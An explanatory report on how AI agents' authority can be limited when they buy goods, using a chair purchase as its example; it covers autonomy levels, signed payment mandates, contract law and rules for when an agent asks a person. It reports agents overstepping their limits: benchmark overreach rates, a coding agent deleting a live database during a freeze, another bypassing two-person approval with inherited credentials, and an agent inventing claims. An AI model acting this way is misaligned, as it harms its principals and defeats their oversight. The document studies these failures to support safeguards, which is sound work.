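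Suppose the manager approves a total of $5,800 for the chairs, or $145 each. The scheduling agent then finds that the only suitable delivery costs another $10 a chair, raising the price to $155. It also has to book the goods lift. The office wants its manager to decide on the order and the surcharge but not on the lift. The table shows who would decide under four rules, assuming an agent's requests for approval go to its immediate user unless the rule names the manager.

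| Rule | Order at $145 | Surcharge of $10 | Lift booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level for the whole exchange (here, level 4) | manager | buying agent | scheduling agent |
| A level per agent (buying agent 4, scheduling agent 5) | manager | scheduling agent | scheduling agent |
| A level per kind of action (manager approves all spending) | manager | manager | scheduling agent |
| No wider authority for a delegate (ceiling of $150 including delivery) | buying agent | nobody, because $155 is too high | nobody, unless the buying agent may book the lift |

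**One level for the whole exchange** is easy to explain but fits few exchanges. Level 1 would send every calendar check to the manager, while level 5 would let the order go through without the manager seeing it. At level 4, the surcharge goes through without a person's approval because the buying agent counts as the approver. The office could close that gap by requiring a person to confirm any approval an agent gives. It still could not set the level of the supplier's agent, which belongs to another firm.

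**A level per agent** lets the office supervise a new agent closely and a proven one lightly. However, the less supervised agent can undo a decision a person made about the other. In this example, the manager approved $145, but the office pays $155 because whoever chose the scheduling agent's level thought delivery was a minor matter.

**A level per kind of action** gives the office what it wanted in all three cases, because the rule applies to the spending, whichever agent does it. It also lets the office consider whether a mistake can be reversed. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and the tools, not on who authorises it. Cancelling a lift booking takes a moment, while a supplier may refuse to take back 40 chairs even if the manager approved the order.

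This rule depends on correct labels. "Tuesday works for us" looks like scheduling, but sending it costs the office $80 if the supplier's terms include a Tuesday surcharge. Feng and colleagues list how agents at level 4 can reliably recognize consequential actions as an open question. The office could avoid relying on the agent's judgment by having its software treat any acceptance of a supplier's terms as spending.

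**No wider authority for a delegate** limits what agents can pass on to one another. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) draws delegation as a graph in which each link carries goals, context, authority and accountability from one party to the next, and requires authority to be contained along every link. If *A*(*x*) is the set of things that *x* may do, then

*A*(scheduling agent) ⊆ *A*(buying agent) ⊆ *A*(office).

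The same holds for a chain of any length, so the last agent cannot do anything the first party could not. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) builds a similar narrowing of scope into a permission-checking system and backs it with formal proofs.

Containment does not stop agents from jointly exceeding a budget. If the buying agent may spend $6,000 and lets the scheduling agent spend $6,000 too, each stays within its own authority, but together they can spend $12,000. The buying agent has to split its $6,000 with the scheduling agent, just as agents have to divide a shared allowance of runs.

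The rule also has to cover approvals. If the buying agent needs the manager's consent to place an order, it must not be able to let the scheduling agent place one without that consent. A delegate can still have a higher autonomy level than its delegator, as long as it acts alone only where the delegator could too. For example, a level-4 buying agent could let a level-5 scheduling agent choose delivery dates but not accept surcharges.

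Specialist agents are harder to fit in. The scheduling agent is useful because it can open the lift calendar, which the buying agent may have no permission to do. Strict containment would forbid the handoff. If the office gives the scheduling agent direct access, that agent can do something its immediate user can't, and someone may trick it into misusing that access. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem. For example, the supplier's agent could ask for the lift to be kept free all week, and the buying agent could pass the request on as if it came from the office.

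Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose stricter limits in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They want an agent that passes on part of its task to grant only the permissions that part requires, even if it could grant more. They would also limit access by operation, so that the scheduling agent could read the whole calendar but write to only one day. "Meta-permissions" would control which permissions an agent may grant. An agent that is good at buying chairs may judge other agents poorly, so it might need an outside checker to approve the transfer.

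Some scales have a separate level for delegation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines five levels, from A0 to A4. An agent at A0 may only observe. One at A3 may carry out consequential actions by itself within set bounds, but only an agent at A4 may also delegate bounded authority to others. The office could put its scheduling agent at A3 to prevent it from passing the job to an agent the office hadn't chosen.

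For the chairs, the best arrangement combines the last two rules. The office would set autonomy levels by kind of action, send any agent's request for spending approval to the manager, and prevent agents from passing on money or autonomy they do not have.

### All low or all high

Feng and colleagues point out that in a team made up only of level-1 agents, every agent waits for an operator to give it work. The buying agent would contact the scheduling agent only when the manager told it to, and the scheduling agent would need a separate instruction to open the calendar. The manager would be coordinating both agents and might find it quicker to ring the supplier.

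They worry that the members of a team of level-5 agents may communicate very little, which makes the system hard to steer, debug and audit. They expect a mixture of levels, or many level-2 agents working together, to be more useful.

These are predictions, and the one about level-5 agents may not hold generally. The agents in Anthropic's shop communicated far too much when left alone, and their all-night chats would also be tedious to audit. Frequent consultation in level-2 teams makes exchanges longer and so more expensive. A stronger reason to mix levels is that the tasks differ, since the order needs a person's judgment and the lift booking does not.

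### Autonomy certificates

An office that deals with another firm's agent usually cannot tell what level it runs at. Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. It would work like this:

1. The developer gives an independent body a working copy of the agent for private testing. The body could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company.
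2. The developer also submits an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher.
3. The independent body runs its own tests against the claims in that case.
4. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate for that level. If not, it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
5. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.
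6. If the developer changes the agent or its environment, it has to renew the certificate, though a minor change may need only a short review.

Certificates could help safety testers decide what to focus on. For an agent at level 4 or 5, they might concentrate on its long-term planning, and for one at level 2 or 3, on how it decides when to ask. Feng and colleagues also warn against treating a lower level as proof of lower risk. An agent that needs only one easy approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none.

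If the supplier's agent has a level-4 certificate, it should ask someone at the supplier before taking consequential actions. That person works for the supplier and has no duty to protect the office from a bad price. The certificate would be more useful for judging whether an offer is likely to be final, since a level-4 agent may still need the supplier's approval.

### Assisted evaluation

To certify an agent, somebody has to measure its level. Ordinary benchmarks record whether an agent completes tasks, but Feng and colleagues want to know how much help it needs to do so. In their *assisted evaluation*, a user stands by to help, and this user can be a person or another AI. For the buying agent, the test might consist of 50 practice purchases with a pass mark of 90%:

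1. The agent works without help. If it reaches the pass mark, it counts as level 5. Suppose it completes only 60% of the purchases.
2. The user now approves or rejects actions, as at level 4. The agent reaches 78%.
3. The user also gives advice and preferences, as at level 3. The agent reaches 94% and passes.
4. The evaluators compare the log of the user's involvement with the descriptions of the five levels, and rate the agent at level 3.

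Confirming a level-1 agent this way takes five rounds. To save money, evaluators can start at the level they expect, then reduce the help if the agent passes and increase it if the agent fails.

The result depends on the pass mark. At 75%, the same agent would have passed in the second round and counted as level 4.

The method also fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is a design choice, because it partly measures skill. A developer might build a careless buying agent to place orders without asking anyone. If the agent fails alone but passes once a user advises it, it is rated level 3, even though it would still order without asking in the office. A capable agent with instructions to consult its user might complete every test purchase alone and be rated level 5 if nothing forces it to wait for an answer. A certifying body would learn more by withholding approval and checking whether the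 agent orders anyway.

Feng and colleagues propose both ideas but report no trial of either. They therefore have no evidence on whether two certifying bodies would give the same agent the same level, or whether an agent that stays at level 3 in private tests would stay there when a stranger's agent pressed it for a quick answer.

Developers also publish little that a certifier could use. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, all of which had to reach at least level 2 on the five-level scale to be included. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations.

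### How governments and companies set levels

Singapore has adapted the five levels into official guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, has four levels of human involvement:

- The agent proposes, and a human reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and the human collaborate, with approval at significant steps such as any payment.
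- The agent operates, and a human approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount.
- The agent operates, and a human observes or audits its actions afterwards.

IMDA's levels omit the consultant role, and the remaining names do not exactly match those of Feng and colleagues. A buying agent that works alone but asks before every payment would be at Feng and colleagues' approver level and at IMDA's collaborative level. At IMDA's third level, with a $10,000 threshold, the $5,800 chair order would need no approval. Two firms that both say their agents have a human approver may therefore mean quite different things.

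IMDA treats autonomy as one risk factor among several. An agent with more freedom to choose its own steps is less predictable and so more likely to make an error. The harm from an error depends on other factors, such as what the agent can change and whether anyone can reverse the change. IMDA also applies the containment rule to people, who should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. It admits that current identity systems don't work well when one agent serves several people with different permissions or creates further agents to help it.

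The framework's case studies show companies setting levels in different ways. Dayos, which automates business software, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | password resets | resolve the request with the employee who made it, subject to audits every two weeks |
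| 30% | failed connections between systems | diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | security changes | nothing |

Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, has a separate autonomy level for each of three kinds of action, and it also varies how long an approval lasts. Reading files needs no approval, permission to edit them expires at the end of the session, and permission to run a command can be permanent for a project.

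The drug company MSD sorts whole agents into five levels, which determine how much review they get before use. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the highest may also need testing and a review of how they fit into the company's systems. By default, MSD also restricts agents supplied by software vendors to those vendors' own products. If the office did the same, a scheduling agent that came with its building-management software could book the lift but could not change an order in the purchasing system.

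At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC group, agents draft reports on where a client's wealth came from. They run only when a set workflow calls them, perform narrow tasks such as extracting figures, and make no decisions. Because no agent can launch new work on its own, there is a limit to what one can start in another.

### Authority that changes with trust

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fixed level will not suit agents that deal with many strangers. They propose "graduated authority", in which an agent with little track record has spending caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a good reputation works with little interference. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, software would cancel its permissions along the whole chain of delegation. They note that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. For example, 500 successful lift bookings are very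 little evidence of how a scheduling agent would handle a $400 surcharge.

In a long chain of agents, a request can also drift from its original purpose even if every agent stays within its permissions. Each agent may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, without checking whether it still serves that purpose. For example, an office manager wants chairs before new staff arrive on 1 March. The buying agent shortens this to "delivery before 1 March", and the scheduling agent, finding no lorry free, asks a courier's agent for "delivery before 1 March at any price". Each message is a plausible version of the last, but the manager never agreed to the final one.

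Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point agreed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Software cannot pay damages, so a company would have to accept the liability for its agent. The framework is a design without experimental results, but an office could adopt a simple version today. Its scheduling agent would have to go back to the manager before bringing in any agent from another firm, so the manager would see "at any price" before the courier did.

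## What an agent may agree to without asking

Whatever its autonomy level, an agent needs an authority limit that covers everything it can spend money on. The scheduling agent could ask for delivery "at any price" because the office had capped the price of the chairs but not the price of delivery.

### The parts of an authority limit

A price ceiling alone leaves a lot open. The buying agent could pay less than $150 a chair and still order stools, pay a stranger or accept delivery in April. A fuller set of limits might look like this:

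| Limit | Setting for the chairs | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| highest price | $6,000 in total, including delivery | a cheap chair with an expensive delivery charge |
| permitted goods | 40 chairs, model A or model B | stools, or 40 matching footrests |
| permitted partners | two approved suppliers | payment to an unknown seller |
| expiry | 20 February | an order placed after the office has bought elsewhere |
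| fixed conditions | delivery before 1 March, two-year warranty | a discount in return for late delivery |
| approval threshold | a person approves any total above $5,600 | a large commitment that nobody has seen |

The threshold and the ceiling create three price bands. The agent may accept up to $140 a chair, must ask the purchasing manager between $140 and $150, and must refuse anything higher. The threshold has to apply to the whole job, because if the job were split into two orders of 20 chairs at $145, each order would come to $2,900 and neither would reach the threshold.

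Fixed conditions need their own line because an agent told to get a low price may trade away everything else. For example, it might accept an excellent price of $128 a chair for delivery on 10 March, even though the chairs would arrive too late for the new staff.

### What the supplier may check and what it should not see

The supplier has good reason to check some of these limits, because it may lose another sale if it sets aside 40 chairs for an agent that had no authority to order them. The office can safely prove that the agent acts for it and may buy this model from this supplier until 20 February.

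The price limits, by contrast, are worth hiding. A supplier that knew the office would go to $150 could refuse to sell at $140, which would cost the office an extra $400. A supplier that knew the approval threshold could aim for exactly $140 to avoid the manager's review. The names of rival suppliers and the other acceptable model are also private preferences, because they show how easily the office could go elsewhere.

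*Selective disclosure* lets the office prove that one entry is on a signed list without revealing the others. The office's software combines each entry with a random string, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. To prove that the supplier is on the list, the agent sends the supplier's entry and its random string. The supplier computes the hash and finds it in the signed list. The supplier may be able to count the other names, but it cannot guess them because it lacks their random strings.

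A price ceiling is harder to hide, because whoever compares the price with the ceiling normally has to know both. One solution is to have someone other than the seller make the comparison.

### How signed mandates work in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, divides the checks in this way. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Version 0.2, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, authorises purchases with *mandates*, signed digital documents in which any later change can be detected.

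A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant checks it. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network and the *credential provider*, the service that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. Either mandate can be *closed*, authorising one finished order, or *open*, setting constraints for an order that does not exist yet.

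A person approves mandates on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app. The protocol treats an agent as a potential attacker, so no language model may run this surface, and ordinary code must carry out every check. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes the aim as constraining agents that are not inherently trustworthy.

Suppose the buying agent has negotiated a price of $145, which is above the threshold, and the purchasing manager is available. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example of the "human present" flow, which for the chairs would go like this:

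1. The supplier creates and signs a checkout for 40 chairs at a total of $5,800.
2. The buying agent chooses a payment method and drafts both closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the checkout, so nobody can change the price afterwards without breaking the match.
3. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the manager, confirms the manager's identity, for instance by fingerprint, and signs them.
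4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier, which compares the mandate with its own checkout and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to this checkout. The processor and the supplier then return signed receipts.

If the manager wants the agent to buy alone, the approval comes before the negotiation:

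1. The agent drafts open mandates and describes the purchase as it understands it.
2. The manager reads the constraints on the trusted surface and approves them. The surface signs the mandates, which include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. The manager can now leave.
3. The agent negotiates, and the supplier signs a checkout for the agreed order.
4. The agent fills in closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key.
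5. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It issues a token only if the order meets the manager's constraints on payment.
6. The supplier receives the token and both Checkout Mandates, and checks the constraints on goods and merchants. The payment then continues as before.

In the second flow, a merchant or credential provider that cannot tell whether an order meets a constraint can return an `unresolved_constraint` error. The error brings the person back to approve the finished order, as in the first flow.

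### A mandate for the chairs

The office could write its limits using the fields in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate*. Its open mandates would look like this:

| Mandate | Field | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkout | `checkout.line_items` | 40 chairs, model A or model B | supplier |
| checkout | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | the two approved suppliers | supplier, which sees only its own name |
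| payment | `payment.amount_range` | at most 560000, in USD | payment firms |
| payment | `payment.allowed_payees` | the two approved suppliers | payment firms |
| payment | `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | the office's purchasing card | payment firms |
| payment | `payment.reference` | hash of the open Checkout Mandate | payment firms |
| both | `cnf` | the buying agent's public key | everyone who receives the mandate |
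| both | `exp` | 20 February, 5 p.m. | everyone who receives the mandate |

The mandate's maximum is the approval threshold of $5,600, so the agent can complete any order up to that amount alone. For a more expensive order, it needs the manager's signature on the finished checkout. The $6,000 ceiling isn't in the mandate and remains an instruction to the agent and the manager.

The maximum is in cents, so an office that entered 5600 to mean $5,600 would authorise only $56. The specification's example for this field is 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents, so a developer who copied it could easily get the unit wrong. A test purchase would reveal the mistake.

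AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish, and its sample mandates last one hour. A mandate that runs for weeks, as a slow negotiation may require, gives anyone who steals the agent's key more time to use it.

The quantity has to match exactly. The agent cannot add footrests, and it cannot order 25 chairs even if it learns about the 15 in the basement. It would have to ask for a new mandate.

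More seriously, the standard fields don't cover delivery terms. `payment.execution_date` restricts only the day of payment, so an order that arrives on 10 March could pass every check. AP2 allows new constraints if somebody defines a unique name, a data format and a method of evaluation. The office could define one for delivery dates, but it would work only with suppliers whose software supports it. Until such a constraint is in use, the manager or the office's own software has to check the delivery date.

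The supplier receives only the Checkout Mandate, so it can verify the agent's authority without seeing the $5,600 maximum. However, AP2 lets one company play several roles, and a large supplier may process its own payments. Its payment department would then see the maximum. The supplier has already signed a checkout at an agreed price by then, so seeing the maximum can't affect this order, but the supplier could use it in the next negotiation.

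AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This should prevent a second order for 40 chairs, but the rule works only if the agent follows it, and AP2 is otherwise designed not to trust the agent. An office should choose a credential provider that keeps a record of used mandates and refuses repeats.

The current version does not cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so the buying agent cannot give the scheduling agent part of its spending authority. If the supplier demands its $80 Tuesday surcharge after the order, the scheduling agent has no mandate to pay it and must go back to someone who can authorise a new payment. This is safer for this office.

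Card payments often lack the information these checks need. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange details of what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments.

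### How often agents exceed their authority

Mandates would matter less if agents reliably kept to their instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and shopping. The tasks are based on 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its principal asked.

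Each task consists of an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the principal's account. The agent can always complete the task without overstepping its authority, and the software never blocks the forbidden actions. A simulated principal answers questions but does not volunteer warnings.

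The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent toolkits, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

Agents took a forbidden action in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so completion was no sign that they had behaved properly. Overall, the rate of forbidden actions was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). For some models, the rate varied by toolkit. GPT-5.6 Sol took a forbidden action in about 14% of runs in two toolkits and 18.9% in the third.

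In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under everyday pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient approved procedure, compared with 17.6% of runs in which somebody had planted malicious instructions. Another everyday pressure is a person without authority presenting an out-of-bounds action as reasonable or urgent. A supplier's agent may do this in every negotiation, for example by mentioning that most customers take the extended warranty.

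Zhang and colleagues overgeneralise when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. Every task they tested came from a known case of overreach, or a variation on one, and included some pressure to overstep. Agents may overstep less often in everyday purchases. On the other hand, the benchmark misses any forbidden action that isn't on the task's list. Its runs also lasted about five minutes at most, and long negotiations may give an agent more opportunities to drift from its instructions.

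Agents that asked the principal a question before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for model, toolkit, effort and subject, but it does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, since cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, it asked only after its first forbidden action, too late for the principal to prevent it.

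Users' own complaints offer a different kind of evidence. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, most of them from communities interested in coding or in running models at home. A model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent mishandling delegated work, and they contained 6,623 separate failures. Four of the study's 23 categories concern what an agent may do without asking:

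| Failure | What it would mean for the chairs | Reports | Share of all reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsanctioned scope expansion | also ordering desks | 498 | 7.5% |
| under-escalation | placing a final order without the required approval | 276 | 4.2% |
| over-escalation | asking permission to open a catalogue | 81 | 1.2% |
| unsanctioned delegation | giving another agent access to the company card | 42 | 0.6% |

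These percentages are shares of reported failures. They don't show how often agents fail, because nobody counted the tasks that went well. Users reported under-escalation more than three times as often as over-escalation, but people may be more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that asked a needless question.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read descriptions of the failures and said which they had experienced. The survey ranking barely correlated with the ranking from Reddit. The users considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice, which is a problem for any office that relies on its staff to spot overreach.

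### Limits in prompts and limits in payment software

AuthorizationBench tests agents whose limits are stated in words but not enforced by software. If software had blocked the forbidden actions, many agents would presumably still have attempted them, but failed.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents with AI agents and chatbots, including two in which a limit failed to stop an agent. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a business's live database during a freeze on all changes. The agent still had access to delete the data, so the freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it. In the same year, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a fault. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and an AWS service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

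The Kiro incident shows that a strict approval process is of little use if an agent has credentials that let it bypass the process. The office's AP2 mandate would also be of little use if the buying agent could pay with the manager's saved card on a shopping website. The agent's only means of payment should be the one that checks its mandate.

Payment software and messaging software catch different mistakes:

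| What the buying agent does | Limit in the prompt only | Check on outgoing messages | AP2 mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts $160 a chair in a message | nothing stops it | blocks the message if it can identify the price | lets the message through, but the $6,400 payment fails |
| pays an unapproved supplier | nothing stops it | may miss it | payment fails |
| accepts delivery on 10 March | nothing stops it | blocks the message if it can identify the date | lets it through |
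| promises to order again next year | nothing stops it | may miss it | lets it through |

A prompt can state any of these limits, even a general instruction not to make promises, but software can reliably enforce only limits on things it can compare exactly, such as amounts, dates and names. If the office's agent must use a fixed form to accept offers, the orchestrator can check the fields and discard any acceptance written in ordinary prose. To catch promises about next year, the office may need a second model to read the messages, and that model will also make mistakes.

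Enforcement also has to prevent agents from avoiding it. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online checkouts that works with AP2, a merchant and an agent can agree to use mandates. Once they have, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) requires the session to fail if the agent tries to complete the purchase without one. Otherwise, an agent whose mandate had expired could leave it out.

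A change to one limit can loosen another. Dakota, which provides payment software, gives each payee on an agent's mandate a separate budget. If the office allowed $5,600 per supplier and later approved another supplier, its agent could spend an extra $5,600 even though nobody had changed an amount. Dakota therefore requires an overall limit on either the total amount or the number of payments before a customer can add a payee. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget. Removing a payee is always allowed.

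### When a deal binds the principal

A failed payment does not necessarily cancel a deal. If the buying agent writes "we accept 40 chairs at $160" and its mandate then blocks the $6,400 payment, the supplier may argue that the office has a contract and has not paid.

The main US law on this question is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The act's official commentary treats such an agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters thought AI might one day let these programs act autonomously, and left courts room to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

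Section 14 removes the objection that no person was involved, but a court would still apply ordinary contract law to decide whether the supplier made a definite offer and the office's agent accepted it. "That could work for us" might fail that test, while "we accept 40 chairs at $160" would probably pass. The $150 ceiling in the agent's private instructions would be a weak defence, because the supplier had no way of knowing about it.

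UETA's section 10, which covers errors, protects people more than agents. Suppose the purchasing manager orders directly from the supplier's agent and types 400 instead of 40. If the supplier's agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, the manager can get out of the order by promptly reporting the mistake, following reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and not using or benefiting from them. This protection covers only errors by individuals, so it doesn't apply when a buying agent makes the same mistake.

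Another rule in section 10 can protect a company that uses an agent. If the two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. The rule concerns changes and errors in transmission, so it would help if the order for 40 chairs arrived as an order for 400, but it would help less if an agent deliberately accepted a bad price. Ordinary contract law covers the remaining cases, and US courts may release a party from a one-sided mistake if the other side had reason to know of it.

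The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change this.

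A separate provision limits what the other side can gain from the surprise. The supplier may not rely on an action by the buying agent if two things are true: the office could not reasonably have expected the action, and the supplier knew or should have known that the office did not expect it. Applied to the chairs, the provision might work like this:

| What the buying agent accepts | Could the supplier tell that something was wrong? | Likely result |
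|---|---|---|
| $160 a chair, after an opening price of $180 | no, the price looks like a normal compromise | the deal stands |
| $1,600 a chair | yes, the price is nearly nine times the supplier's own opening price | the supplier cannot rely on it |
| $160 a chair, after the supplier's agent falsely wrote that the office had raised its ceiling | yes, if the supplier knew what its agent had written | the office has a strong case |

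The last case raises the question of what a company knows when only its software took part. Singapore's highest court considered a version of this question in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a fault on an exchange, a trading program sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The court ruled against the exchange. Because the program could not know anything, the judges asked what its programmer had known when writing it, and found that he had not been trying to exploit other traders' mistakes.

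That test suits a program that follows fixed rules better than it suits a language model, whose developer cannot predict each sentence and whose user may never read the transcript. If the supplier's agent invents a claim about the office's ceiling, it may be that nobody at the supplier knew, and a court would have to decide whether somebody should have known.

Keeping its price limit secret therefore weakens the office's legal position, because a supplier that cannot see the limit can more easily argue that it relied on the deal in good faith. But the office can tell the supplier what makes an order binding without revealing the limit. Before the talks, it could have the supplier agree in writing that the agent's messages are only proposals, and that an order binds the office only when it comes with a valid signed mandate. The supplier would then have a reason to check the mandate before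 setting aside 40 chairs, and a mistaken "we accept" from the agent at $160 would not be an order.

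## When an agent must pause and ask a person

Price bands and mandates settle many questions before the exchange begins, but others come up only once it is under way. The supplier might discontinue model A halfway through, or offer a discount on 60 chairs. The agent may then need to ask a person how to respond.

An agent that decides for itself when to ask may ask too late, as happened in many AuthorizationBench runs. The office can instead have its orchestrator check for common triggers before each message or order goes out:

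| Trigger | Example from the chair order | What a person could add |
|---|---|---|
| an authority limit is near | the supplier wants $145, and the agent may accept only $140 alone | permission to spend more |
| information is missing | the agent has no record of the office's existing furniture | the 15 chairs in the basement |
| agents disagree | the buying agent wants the cheapest delivery day, but the lift is busy | a choice between cost and convenience |
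| confidence is low | the agent cannot tell whether a price includes delivery | often nothing, because only the supplier knows |
| the round limit has run out | the two sides are $2 apart after ten messages | more messages, or a decision to accept |
| the action is irreversible | the supplier takes no returns | a last check before the order |

A question about the supplier's terms should go to the supplier, since asking the manager would only add delay. The other triggers need precise definitions before software can check them.

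### SW4RM's written rules

SW4RM, the coordination protocol with the oscillation limit, defines several of these triggers in numbers. Reviewing agents score a document from 0 to 10, state their confidence from 0 to 1, and record whether it meets the minimum standard. A coordinator then combines the reviews. With the default settings, it approves a document automatically only if every condition in the middle column holds, and it must ask a person if any condition in the right-hand column holds:

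| Measure | Needed for automatic approval | Sends the document to a person |
|---|---|---|
| weighted average score | at least 7.0 | – |
| confidence | average of at least 0.7 | any reviewer below 0.3 |
| standard deviation of the scores | at most 2.0 | above 3.0 |
| share of reviewers who pass it | at least 80% | – |
| request | – | any reviewer asks for a person |
| time | – | the deadline passes before enough reviews arrive |

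A document that meets neither set of conditions can go back to its author for revision.

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average, so a limit of 3.0 allows wide disagreement. If three agents reviewed the draft chair order and gave it 9, 8 and 6, the standard deviation would be only 1.2. Scores of 9, 8 and 4 give 2.2, which blocks automatic approval but does not bring in a person. Scores of 9, 9 and 2 give 3.3, which does bring in a person. SW4RM does not specify which of two common formulas to use, and the choice matters when there are few reviewers. Scores of 8 and 3 have a standard deviation of 2.5 under one formula and 3.5 under the other, so only the second would send the order to the manager.

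Adding reviewers also adds interruptions. If each reviewer has an independent 5% chance of reporting confidence below 0.3, three reviewers will trigger a question 14% of the time and ten will do so 40% of the time. Agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that an order is right, because three copies of one model could all confidently rate the chair order 9 without any information about the basement.

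SW4RM's pause setting also affects how often the manager has to step in. In a ten-round negotiation, pausing between rounds would interrupt the manager nine times. Pausing only before final acceptance would interrupt the manager once, but the manager may only then learn that the agent spent ten rounds bargaining over the wrong quantity. The office could ask the manager to confirm the quantity before the talks start and then have the agent pause only before acceptance.

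### When a question is worth its cost

None of SW4RM's thresholds depends on how much money is at stake, but a simple calculation can take the amount into account. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is about to make a bad commitment, *L* the loss if it does, and *q* the chance that a person reviewing the commitment would catch the mistake. Let *c* be the value of the attention that person spends and *w* the loss from waiting for an answer.

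If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* · *L*. If it asks, the office pays *c* + *w*, and a bad commitment gets through only when the person misses it:

cost of asking = *c* + *w* + *p* · (1 − *q*) · *L*.

Asking is cheaper when this is less than *p* · *L*, which simplifies to

*p* · *q* · *L* > *c* + *w*.

Suppose 2% of the agent's commitments are bad and the manager catches 70% of those when asked. Each question costs $15, of which $10 is for ten minutes of the manager's time and $5 is for the delay. If a mistake would cost $3,000, asking saves an expected $42, so the agent should ask. If a mistake would cost $500, asking saves only $7, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The break-even loss is $15/0.014, or about $1,070.

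The loss that matters is the money the office could not recover, which may be much less than the price. Buying 15 unneeded chairs at $145 would waste $2,175 if the supplier refuses returns, so asking would save an expected $30. If the supplier takes them back for a 20% fee, the loss falls to $435 and the expected saving to $6. The agent would then be right not to ask, even though the order is the same size.

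The triggers in the table correspond to different parts of the formula. Low confidence suggests a high *p*, and an irreversible action has a high *L*. If the person knows something the agent doesn't, *q* is high. An offer about to expire raises *w*. For example, if waiting creates a 10% risk of losing a deal worth $400, *w* is $40 and the break-even loss rises to about $3,570.

Versions of this comparison predate language models. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) credits Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel with a 1999 rule under which an agent hands over a decision when doing so has the higher expected value. Other early systems used only part of this calculation. One handed over decisions whenever uncertainty was high, regardless of the stakes, and another did so whenever a mistake could cause significant harm, however unlikely the mistake was.

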